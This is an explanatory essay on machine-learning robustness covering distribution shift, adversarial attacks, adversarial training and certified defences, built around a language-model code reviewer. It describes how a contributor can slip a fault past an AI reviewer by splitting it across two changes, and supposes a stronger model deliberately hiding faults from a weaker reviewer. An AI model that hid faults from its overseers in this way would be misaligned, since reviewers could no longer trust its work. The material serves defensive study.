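# Robustness types in machine learning: distribution shift, malicious input and extrapolation to future capabilities

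## What robustness means and the terms needed

A machine learning system is robust if it continues to behave as intended when conditions differ from those of training and testing. A system can pass every test its developers set and still fail in use. It may meet inputs that the tests did not contain, someone may search for inputs that make it fail, or the system and its surroundings may become more capable after testing. Researchers use the word "robustness" for all three cases, often without defining it. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of the concept, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) noted that three influential textbooks do not list robustness in their indexes, and that surveys tend to cover only one narrow kind each.

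### Training and testing

Developers build a machine learning system from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs come closer to the right answers. The training distribution is the range of inputs the system is trained on and how often each kind of input appears.

A software company might use a language model to review proposed code changes for security faults. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. If nine in ten of the model's training examples are in two popular programming languages and one in a thousand is in an old, rarely used language, the old language is within the range of the training data. But training has done almost nothing to make the model accurate on code in that language,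 so the definition needs to include frequencies.

To find out how well training has worked, developers usually split their data at random into three parts, as Freiesleben and Grote describe. They fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as how large each adjustment should be, and keep the test data out of the process until the end. The test error is the model's average error on the test data. Because the split is random, the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so the test error is a good estimate of how often the model will go wrong on further inputs from that source.

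Two models can give the same output on every test input and different outputs on all other inputs. Their test scores are then identical and cannot show which model will fail elsewhere. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that owed part of its good performance to incidental marks, such as hooks at the edges of the images. A rule based on hooks passes any test whose images have the same hooks, but is likely to produce wrong diagnoses in a hospital where they are missing. Another model had graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because clinic staff had taken them in poor light.

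*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) distinguishes robustness from generalisation, which is success on new data from the same distribution. A robust system has to keep its error low both on the distribution its developers used in the laboratory and on the one it encounters in deployment, which may differ.

### Average case and worst case

A test score is also an average, and an average can hide a great deal. Suppose the company compares two reviewers on code changes that each contain one fault, with these invented results:

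| Kind of code change | Share of changes | Faults caught by reviewer A | Faults caught by reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common language, plain fault | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Common language, fault spread over several files | 8% | 70% | 80% |
| Rare language | 2% | 10% | 75% |
| **Average over all changes** | 100% | **91.3%** | **84.4%** |
| **Worst group** | | **10%** | **75%** |

Average-case performance is how well a system does over typical inputs, measured by averaging each group's result, weighted by the group's share of the inputs. Reviewer A scores about seven points higher on this measure, so a company that looks only at the test score will choose it. Worst-case performance is how well a system does on the worst allowed input, and A does far worse on that measure.

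Suppose the company then buys another firm whose software is in the rare language, so that this language's share rises from 2% to 30% and the share of plain faults in common languages falls to 62%. Neither model has changed, but A's average drops to 67.5%, while B's drops only to 81.6%. A contributor who wants to slip a fault past the reviewer will write in the rare language whatever A's average is, because A misses nine faults in ten there.

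The bottom row of the table gives a softened worst case, the score on the worst group. The strict worst case is the single worst input, and by that standard both reviewers score zero because each misses something. A buyer can therefore learn little from a worst-case figure without knowing which inputs are allowed. Training a model to withstand every permitted disturbance also often makes it perform worse on ordinary inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes average-case training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative. It proposes a measure in between, which requires a model to withstand most disturbances, and tests it on three standard collections of small images.

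The gap between average and floor persists in the strongest current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in families of four close variants, with changes such as different names or reordered clauses. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers in all. Across all 18 models, the share of families with at least one correct answer exceeded the share with all sixteen correct by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

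Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the benchmark's construction, so these error rates do not carry over to everyday use. The variants were also small, ordinary changes, and nobody was searching for the worst input. If a model were right 97% of the time on every question, independently on each try, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The observed 85.8% is much higher, which means that the errors cluster on particular questions instead of being scattered evenly. Clustered errors are easier to exploit, because anyone who finds such a question can use it again.

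### Models that judge other models

Much of the evidence on robustness concerns systems that judge other systems. An overseer is the person or model that judges a system's outputs, during training or in use. The code reviewer is an overseer, whether people or other models wrote the code.

A reward model is a model trained to predict human judgements and used to score another model's outputs during training. Typically, people compare pairs of outputs and say which is better, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly. This way, people don't have to judge every output. But the reward model has its own training distribution, made up of the outputs that people compared, and its scores may be unreliable for outputs unlike those.

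Definitions of alignment do not all agree. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, and that in practice much research uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." It defines robustness in nearly the same words, but adds that the behaviour must continue under a broad range of circumstances, so under the narrower definition, robustness is alignment that lasts when circumstances vary.

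Neither definition settles what the intended behaviour is. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls that a separate problem, specification, and uses "robustness" only for staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. The separation is useful because robustness can't correct a wrong specification. If the company's security team wrongly labels a class of faults as harmless, a reviewer trained on those labels will accept them in every language and under every condition.

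### What a robustness claim has to state

The claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect the model is robust, against which changes, and how robustness is measured.

Freiesleben and Grote turned this into a definition with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, for instance the share of faults that the reviewer catches. The modifier is the thing that changes, for instance the mix of programming languages. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target is acceptable. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance. The target is robust if, for every change m in D,

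distance(T, T when M is set to m) ≤ α.

The words "for every" make this a worst-case requirement over the domain, even when the target is an average. In the example above, suppose the target is the average catch rate and the tolerance is five points. The domain is any rise in the rare language's share up to 30% at the expense of plain faults in common languages. Reviewer B is robust because it loses at most 2.8 points, but Reviewer A is not, because it loses 23.8. With a tolerance of 25 points, both would be robust. The appropriate tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

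Stability alone is not enough for robustness. A reviewer that approves every change has a perfectly stable catch rate, because it is zero under all conditions. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this problem by making good performance under training conditions a precondition for robustness. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) adopts their definition for cases such as a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many.

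Researchers disagree about how wide the domain should be. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that safety requires robustness only to the changes one expects to encounter in use. Its reasons are that human judgement also fails on some deliberately constructed cases, and that a developer can sometimes protect a system by keeping attackers away from it instead of making it withstand them. This position is sensible where the conditions of use are predictable. A company can forecast which programming languages its staff will use next year, but it is much less able to forecast how a hostile contributor will hide a fault or what code from a future model will look like.

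Measurements of robustness depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three language models as security reviewers on faults that had occurred in Airbnb's software. They objected to the standard benchmarks because these rely on artificial faults or public databases, and so leave out faults specific to one company's code, such as gaps in an in-house permissions system. A reviewer with a high benchmark score may therefore keep missing the most common fault in the code it is meant to protect.

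In one set-up, the reviewer saw a code change that had introduced a known fault, without being told what the fault was, and a second model judged whether the reviewer's findings would have addressed it. GPT-5.5 did best of the three, finding 57% of 40 faults. In the other set-up, the reviewer searched the whole codebase as it was just before the repair, and Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% of 49 faults. The best reviewer therefore depended on the task. With so few cases the uncertainty is large, about fifteen points either way on the 57%. That score was also measured after the reviewer's instructions had been automatically improved, which can fit them too closely to the test cases. The judging model can also make mistakes, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri accept that its accuracy limits what anyone can conclude from the scores.

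*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) found 28 freely available tools for testing robustness, but only five had received any change to their main code in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. Most of the tools focus on deliberately misleading inputs, and fewer support language models. An inactive tool may still work, but it will not include attacks invented since its last update.

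### Three things that can change

Owotogbe and colleagues divide robustness into two types, according to whether someone has deliberately altered the inputs to mislead the model. *Singapore Consensus 2026* also covers both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure. Work on the safety of more advanced systems adds changes in capability. All three can cause problems for the code reviewer.

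Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the inputs met in use. It can happen without anyone intending harm, and it comes in several types, depending on what has changed. For the reviewer, it happens when a team starts submitting code in a programming language that was rare in training. The programmers want the reviewer to succeed and would gladly label a few hundred examples to help it. The faults in their code are the ones that people ordinarily make in that language.

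Malicious input is input that someone has chosen in order to make the system fail. A careful claim of robustness against it is based on a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. In code review, a contributor may disguise a fault in a change that looks routine and is written in the most common language in the training data. One method is to split the fault across two changes. The first adds dangerous code behind a setting that is switched off, and the second, which looks harmless, switches the setting on. Such faults also occur in Airbnb's records, but Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri left them out of the 40-fault test because neither change introduces the fault by itself. The 57% result therefore doesn't show how well the reviewers would do against someone who used this method deliberately.

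The boundary between these two cases is sometimes unclear. Freiesleben and Grote discuss loan applicants who learn how a credit model works and make small transactions to raise their scores. These applicants choose their inputs with the model in mind, but they want a loan, and the model's failure is a by-product.

Finally, the capability of the system itself or of the systems around it can change. A safety method is robust to growth in capability if it keeps working when the system it is applied to becomes more capable. A related property concerns designs that rely on their parts being about equally capable, such as a code reviewer and the author of the code. Suppose the company tested its reviewer on code by human programmers and now takes its code from a model far stronger than the reviewer. The changes may be longer, and they may be correct or faulty for reasons the reviewer cannot follow.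 If the stronger model makes unintended mistakes, the reviewer faces something like a distribution shift. If it hides faults on purpose, the reviewer faces malicious input from an attacker more skilled than any in its tests. The company could replace the reviewer with a stronger model too, but it would then have to check whether the method that made the old reviewer trustworthy still works on the new one.

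Capability is also harder for developers to check in advance than the other two. They can collect code in a rare language and pay security experts to disguise faults, but they cannot collect samples from a model that does not exist yet. Any evidence about how the reviewer will cope with that model has to come from weaker models or from argument.

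## Distribution shift, when conditions change without anyone intending it

Suppose a code-review model catches 95% of the faults in a company's main programming language and 60% of those in an older one. If nine in ten faults are in the main language, the model catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% overall. The company then takes over an old payroll system, and half of all faults are now in the older language. The catch rate falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, although the model is unchanged. A developer who sees only the overall figure can't tell whether an update made the model worse or the mix of work changed.

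### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the data's probability distribution has changed. Write x for an input, such as a code change or an X-ray, and y for the correct answer, such as "faulty" or "pneumonia". Let p stand for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in use. The probability of meeting an input together with its answer splits in two ways:

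p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the reverse.

In covariate shift, the inputs change and the relation between inputs and answers stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable):

q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x)

The payroll system causes a shift of this kind because more code in the older language arrives, but this doesn't change whether any particular piece of code is faulty. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from one social media platform and must work on another.

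In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but each answer goes with the same kinds of input as before:

q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it detects pneumonia in 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but more patients have it in January.

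Label shift changes how likely a label is for a given input. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 2% chance of having it. During an outbreak in which 5% of patients have pneumonia, that chance rises to about 49%. A developer who treated this as covariate shift would assume that the chance was still 2%, and the detector would miss many of the new cases.

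In concept shift, the inputs look the same and the correct answers change:

q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x)

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the example of hazy patches on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The same thing happens in code review when a security team bans an encryption function it used to allow. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any learning system, because the old data can't be used to work out how the answers will change. The model needs new information, usually new labelled examples.

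Real shifts often combine these types. A new hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients and doctors who label borderline cases differently. The three definitions are still useful because each remedy below relies on something staying fixed, and a developer has to judge whether it has stayed fixed.

### Reweighting the training data

If a developer knows how the inputs will change, the simplest remedy is to make the training data count as though it already had the new mix. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Under covariate shift, the average loss in use equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

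E_q[loss(x, y)] = E_p[ (q(x) / p(x)) × loss(x, y) ]

The weight q(x)/p(x) replaces the old frequency of each input with the new one, and nothing else needs correcting because p(y | x) has not changed. If the share of code in the older language rises from 10% to 50%, each training example in that language gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each example in the main language gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The developer then retrains the model, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

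The method requires every kind of input that occurs in use to appear in training, because it can only reweight existing examples. Unequal weights also make the training data less informative. With 10,000 examples, the 1,000 in the older language carry half the total weight, and the weighted average is only about as precise as one from 3,600 equally weighted examples.

For label shift, the weight is q(y)/p(y), which is harder to find because nobody knows the true answers for the new inputs. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's predictions. They measure how often the model gives each prediction for each true answer on held-out training data. Then they count its predictions on the new inputs and work out which mix of true answers would produce those counts.

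Suppose the pneumonia detector flags 60% of ill patients and 0.04% of healthy ones. These invented rates fit the August figures, since the detector would then flag 0.1% of all patients. If π is the share of patients who are ill in January, then

0.05 = 0.6π + 0.0004(1 − π)

and π is about 8.3%. The real outbreak is well above the 5% that the detector reports. The detector can be quite inaccurate and the estimate will still work, provided that it flags ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones, that both kinds appeared in training, and that p(x | y) has not changed.

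That last condition is the weak point. If the hospital also replaced its scanner in December, the detector might flag more patients for that reason, and the calculation would wrongly indicate an outbreak. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats true labels collected after deployment as necessary for detecting label shift, and acknowledges that they are scarce. A hospital could use the unlabelled estimate as an early warning and have doctors check a random sample of patients before anyone relies on it.

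### Protecting the worst group

Often nobody knows what the new mix will be. Distributionally robust optimisation handles this by preparing for the worst mix in a chosen set. Writing θ for the model's adjustable numbers and Q for the set of distributions to prepare for, the developer looks for

min over θ of [ max over q in Q of E_q[loss(θ; x, y)] ]

The inner part finds the distribution in Q on which the current model does worst, and the outer part adjusts the model to do better on it. Work on malicious input uses an objective of the same form, with an attacker choosing each input.

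In the simplest version, Q is a list of groups, such as programming languages. Training repeatedly measures the average loss in each group, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and updates the model. This protects against every mix of the listed groups, because the loss on a mix is an average of the groups' losses and can't exceed the highest of them. In the opening example, the catch rate can't fall below 60%, however much code arrives in the older language. A developer who wants a better guarantee has to raise that 60%, even if that lowers the 95% somewhat.

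The method's usefulness depends largely on the choice of Q. Michel (2021) writes in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* that Q must cover the distributions the model will really meet, but must not be so pessimistic that no model could do well on all of it. One way to define Q is to list groups, which requires someone who knows the field and can predict which groups will matter. Another is to define it mathematically as every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. This needs no such knowledge, but Michel found that such sets tend to include distributions that are extremely hard to learn or look nothing like real shifts. Neither approach helps with a language that nobody thought to list and that hardly appears in the training data.

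### Testing the remedies on real shifts

Until about 2020, researchers mostly tested these methods on artificial shifts, such as recoloured images of handwritten digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts from real applications, assembled with specialists in each field. They include tissue slides from five hospitals, photographs from 323 wildlife cameras and code from 8,421 software repositories. Some datasets test a model on data from places missing from training, such as a new hospital. Others test it on groups that were present in training, and the aim is to do well on every group, including rare ones.

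Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse after the shift on every dataset, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. One model correctly identified land use in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Some of this difference may be because the African images are harder to classify.

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that cause large drops in performance. They examined but excluded shifts that did not, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and classification of reviews written by new Yelp users. Their results therefore show that harmful shifts are hard to fix, but not how often shifts are harmful.

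Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked in *Accuracy on the Line* whether a model's ordinary test accuracy predicts its accuracy after a shift. Standard theoretical results gave little guidance because they set only loose limits on how far apart the two accuracies can be. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each one on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%.

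For most of the shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives the R² of the fit for four of these shifts. An R² of 1 would mean that one accuracy predicts the other perfectly.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | New images collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
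| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

Models usually lost accuracy after the shift, but their accuracy before it predicted their accuracy after it, roughly along a straight line. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along this line but not above it. This suggests that developers who want better results after a shift can start by improving ordinary accuracy, and that a method claimed to fix distribution shift should have to produce higher accuracy after the shift than the line predicts.

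The tissue slides were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A hospital choosing between two of these models would learn almost nothing from their ordinary test scores. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy after a shift when the training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. Both conditions are common in data collected cheaply from the web.

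### Broader training data

Researchers can also use the line to measure whether a method helps with shift in particular. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary test score. If the line predicts 70% and the model achieves 78%, its effective robustness is eight points. Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that methods that protect models against artificial disturbances, such as added blur, gave little or no protection against natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped in some cases.

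In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP gave much stronger evidence that varied training data improves robustness. CLIP learned to match images with captions from the internet, and it could then sort images into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet's examples. On several shifted versions of ImageNet, its accuracy was far above the line. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so the reason for the gain was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately and found that the variety of the training images explained most of the gain, while the captions, the size of the dataset and the training objective contributed little.

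This result may be due more to the tests containing fewer images that are unfamiliar to CLIP than to CLIP handling unfamiliar images better. A web-scale collection contains sketches, paintings and badly lit photographs, so a test set of sketches is less of a shift for CLIP than for a model trained only on ImageNet. If so, web-scale training helps with shifts that the web covers, but it helps less when a hospital adopts a new staining method or a company's payroll software is written in an old language that hardly appears online.

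Broad pretraining does not always help, either. Miller and colleagues compared models' accuracy on data from the original distribution with their accuracy on shifted data. For wildlife camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different linear trend from the other models. For satellite images and CIFAR-10, they followed the same trend as the others.

### What scale does to the gaps

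Language models now train on much of the public internet, so one might expect larger models to close the remaining gaps by themselves. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested this with 255 models trained on three different collections of text, using between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations each. They compared the error on one group with the error on a reference group as the amount of computation F grew:

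error on the group / error on the reference = γ × F^Δβ

The constant γ sets the initial gap. If Δβ is negative the gap narrows with scale, and if it is positive the gap widens.

As models grew, gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. On the collection of openly licensed text, the smallest models did 29% worse on humanities than on science and technology, and the largest came within 5%. Error fell for every variety of English, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. On the openly licensed text, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at the largest scale Nigerian English was about 5% behind American English and Singaporean English about 2%.

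Countries with more English speakers online had more favourable trends, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties of English. This fits the explanation that groups benefit from scale roughly in proportion to their representation in the training data. A developer who measures the gaps on a small model may therefore fix the wrong one, because the group furthest behind at first may catch up while another falls behind. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Held and colleagues measured only pretraining, before the further training that turns a language model into a product. The widening was also slow, at under 1% for each tenfold increase in computation.

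The strongest models of late 2026 still have weak areas. On the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues set, even the best five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misreading where an arrow points, made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Part of that share comes from the design of the test, since 58% of the questions included an image. But the nine best models also did worse on question families with images, getting 64% to 89% of them consistently right, compared with 83% to 97% of text-only families.

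Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistent score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Across 19 types of question, models tended to get wrong the types that people most often got right, so a developer can't rely on intuition to find a model's weaknesses.

Changed inputs explain only part of this unreliability. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the consistent score to questions that a model got wrong on every try. The other half comes from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others, even though the wording and image were identical. Neither broader data nor reweighting addresses that second half directly. The link to the training distribution was clearer in 8% of wrong answers, where the model either gave the standard answer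 to a familiar puzzle in which a key detail had been changed or accepted a false premise.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since some gaps will remain, a system can also try to recognise inputs it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person. The developer needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples in the model's internal representation. The developer then uses held-out familiar data to choose a threshold, for instance one that flags 5% of that data. The system abstains on any input that scores above the threshold.

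Suppose the code reviewer abstains on 5% of changes in the main language and 80% of those in the older one, and human reviewers catch 90% of the faults in the changes they receive. If the two languages are equally common, abstaining raises the overall catch rate from 77.5% to about 89%. But people must read 42.5% of all changes, up from 12.5% under the old mix. Abstaining therefore reduces the loss of accuracy when conditions change, but requires more human labour at the same time.

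A developer can also check a whole batch of inputs at once. One method Michel describes is to train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If it separates them easily, the inputs have shifted, while accuracy no better than guessing means it found no difference. This test doesn't measure whether a shift does harm. A new logo in the corner of every X-ray, for example, would be easy to detect but might not matter at all.

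Both methods fail under concept shift. When the security team bans an encryption function, code that uses it looks just as familiar as before, so the reviewer confidently approves it. Detecting the problem requires new labels.

### Evidence about one shift and claims about others

The distinctions are finer in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five things that can change: the situation in which the agent starts, how it observes its surroundings, how its chosen actions are computed (for example, with lower numerical precision), how the world responds to an action, and how rewards are assigned. They reanalysed published tests to see whether methods that cope with one change also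 cope with another.

Methods that coped with one kind of shift often failed under another. PIE-G, a method for training agents that act on camera images, succeeded on about 86% of a set of simulated manipulation tasks under training conditions. Its success rate fell to 60% with strongly altered colours and to 16% with a strongly altered camera position. Another method, SGQN, fell from about 89% to 32% with altered colours and to 51% with an altered camera position. PIE-G would therefore look like the more robust method in a paper that tested only colours, but not in one that tested only camera positions. The starting figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs, but the differences are too large for that to matter.

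The timing of a change also affects the result. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot control systems on eight simulated tasks, under 22 changes made before the robot started and 20 made while it was moving. Changes during the task lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average. Under normal conditions, one system succeeded 97.8% of the time and another 93.3%, but changes during the task reduced the first to 70.1% and the second to 73.8%.

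Some robots reached for the usual spot after the target object had moved, or made the same grasping motion after it had been taken away. This may be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. The benchmark's success rates can't show whether it is, and the rate under one change doesn't reliably predict the rate under a similar one. The system LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera view changed before the task began, and 60.8% when it changed midway. The pattern reversed when the container in which the robot had to place an object was moved, with 56.7% success if the move came beforehand and 29.2% if it came during the task.

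## Malicious input, when someone searches for failures

A failure that ordinary users almost never meet can be nearly certain for someone who looks for it. Suppose the code reviewer misses a disguised fault once in 10,000 tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n disguised faults gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

The reviewer catches 99.99% of disguised faults, so a test on a few hundred of them would probably find no misses. But someone who can make 10,000 tries has about a 63% chance of getting at least one fault past the reviewer, and about a 95% chance with 30,000 tries.

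Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each try. Suppose a disguise works only if four details are all right, and each guess at a detail has a one in ten chance of being right. An attacker who guesses all four again on every try needs 10,000 tries on average. If the reviewer's comments reveal which detail gave the fault away, the attacker can get the details right one at a time, in about 40 tries. The attacker can then reuse the disguise or share it with others.

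*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case from an artificial dataset, in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that got fewer than one in a hundred million ordinary inputs wrong. Nobody had shown an equally tight relation between test error and vulnerability to attack for real images, but the case shows that a tiny test error doesn't prove a model is secure.

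### Describing the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For instance, an attacker who can edit the verdicts will defeat any reviewer, so a developer who has not excluded such attackers has claimed too much.

Goals matter because it is easier to cause any error than a particular one. A contributor who wants one specific back door in the payroll system has a harder task than one who would be happy with any fault. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internal numbers down to a limited number of tries with only the verdicts visible. As for capabilities, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

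| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could notice | No convincing real case found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
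| Anything at all | An object held up to a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

The hostile contributor belongs in the fourth row, since the code can take any form as long as the fault still works.

The order of moves also matters. If attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, as with spam filters. Defenders of a released model usually have to move first, and attackers can then study the defenses.

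### Training against the worst allowed change

Much of the research on defences pursues one mathematical objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

min over θ of E over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is an input, y its correct answer and θ the model's adjustable numbers. L is the loss, and D is the distribution that the pairs of x and y come from. S is the set of allowed changes, δ is one of them, and x + δ is the altered input. The inner part finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each input. E averages those worst losses over all inputs, and training looks for the θ that minimizes this average.

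The objective takes the worst case over the attacker's changes to each input but averages over inputs, so a model can score well on it and still have a few inputs on which the attacker always wins.

A small calculation shows how much the choice of δ matters. Suppose a simple model classifies grey images of 784 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one picture of a cat, the total is 2, and S lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically changes by about 0.06. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten the rest, which lowers the total by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 1.57. That is 28 times the typical effect of the random changes. The model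 still answers "cat", but if S allowed changes of up to 0.2, the attacker could lower the total to about −1.1 and the answer would be wrong.

A neural network is not a simple sum, so nobody can read the worst change off its weights. Adversarial training therefore searches for it:

1. Take a batch of training examples and give each one a random allowed change.
2. Calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
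3. If the change is now outside S, move it back to the nearest allowed change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until the loss stops rising.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered examples, then take the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way on two standard collections of small images, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On the digits, their best network stayed more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 46%. Attackers without direct access to the networks did less damage, and accuracy stayed above 95% on the digits and 64% on CIFAR-10. The networks needed much more capacity than ordinary inputs alone would have required.

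If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed attack can fool the model. But the search in steps 2 to 4 may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and kept finding similar losses. This is good evidence that the search works, but it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change. The 89% is therefore an upper limit that a better attack could lower. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, adds that training on adversarial examples gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tried adversarial training on a language-model task, where S can't be defined by a short list of pixel changes.

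### Proving that no allowed change works

Certified defence replaces the search with a proof. For a model f and an input x, the survey defines

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }

which is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. For the simple cat model, ρ is 2 / (784 × 0.02), or about 0.128 per pixel. A successful attack proves that ρ is no larger than the change it used. A certificate proves that ρ is at least a certain size.

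Calculating ρ exactly is usually far too slow for a large network, so certification methods calculate a lower limit on it instead. One method starts with the range of values each pixel could take. If a pixel's brightness is 0.5 and may change by 0.1, its range is 0.4 to 0.6. From these ranges, the method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could take, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the chosen answer is higher than the highest possible score for every other answer, no allowed change can alter the answer.

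The ranges are too wide because they allow every unit to reach its extreme at once, even if no single image could cause that. The excess usually grows with each layer. An image may therefore be safe even without a certificate. Developers often train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

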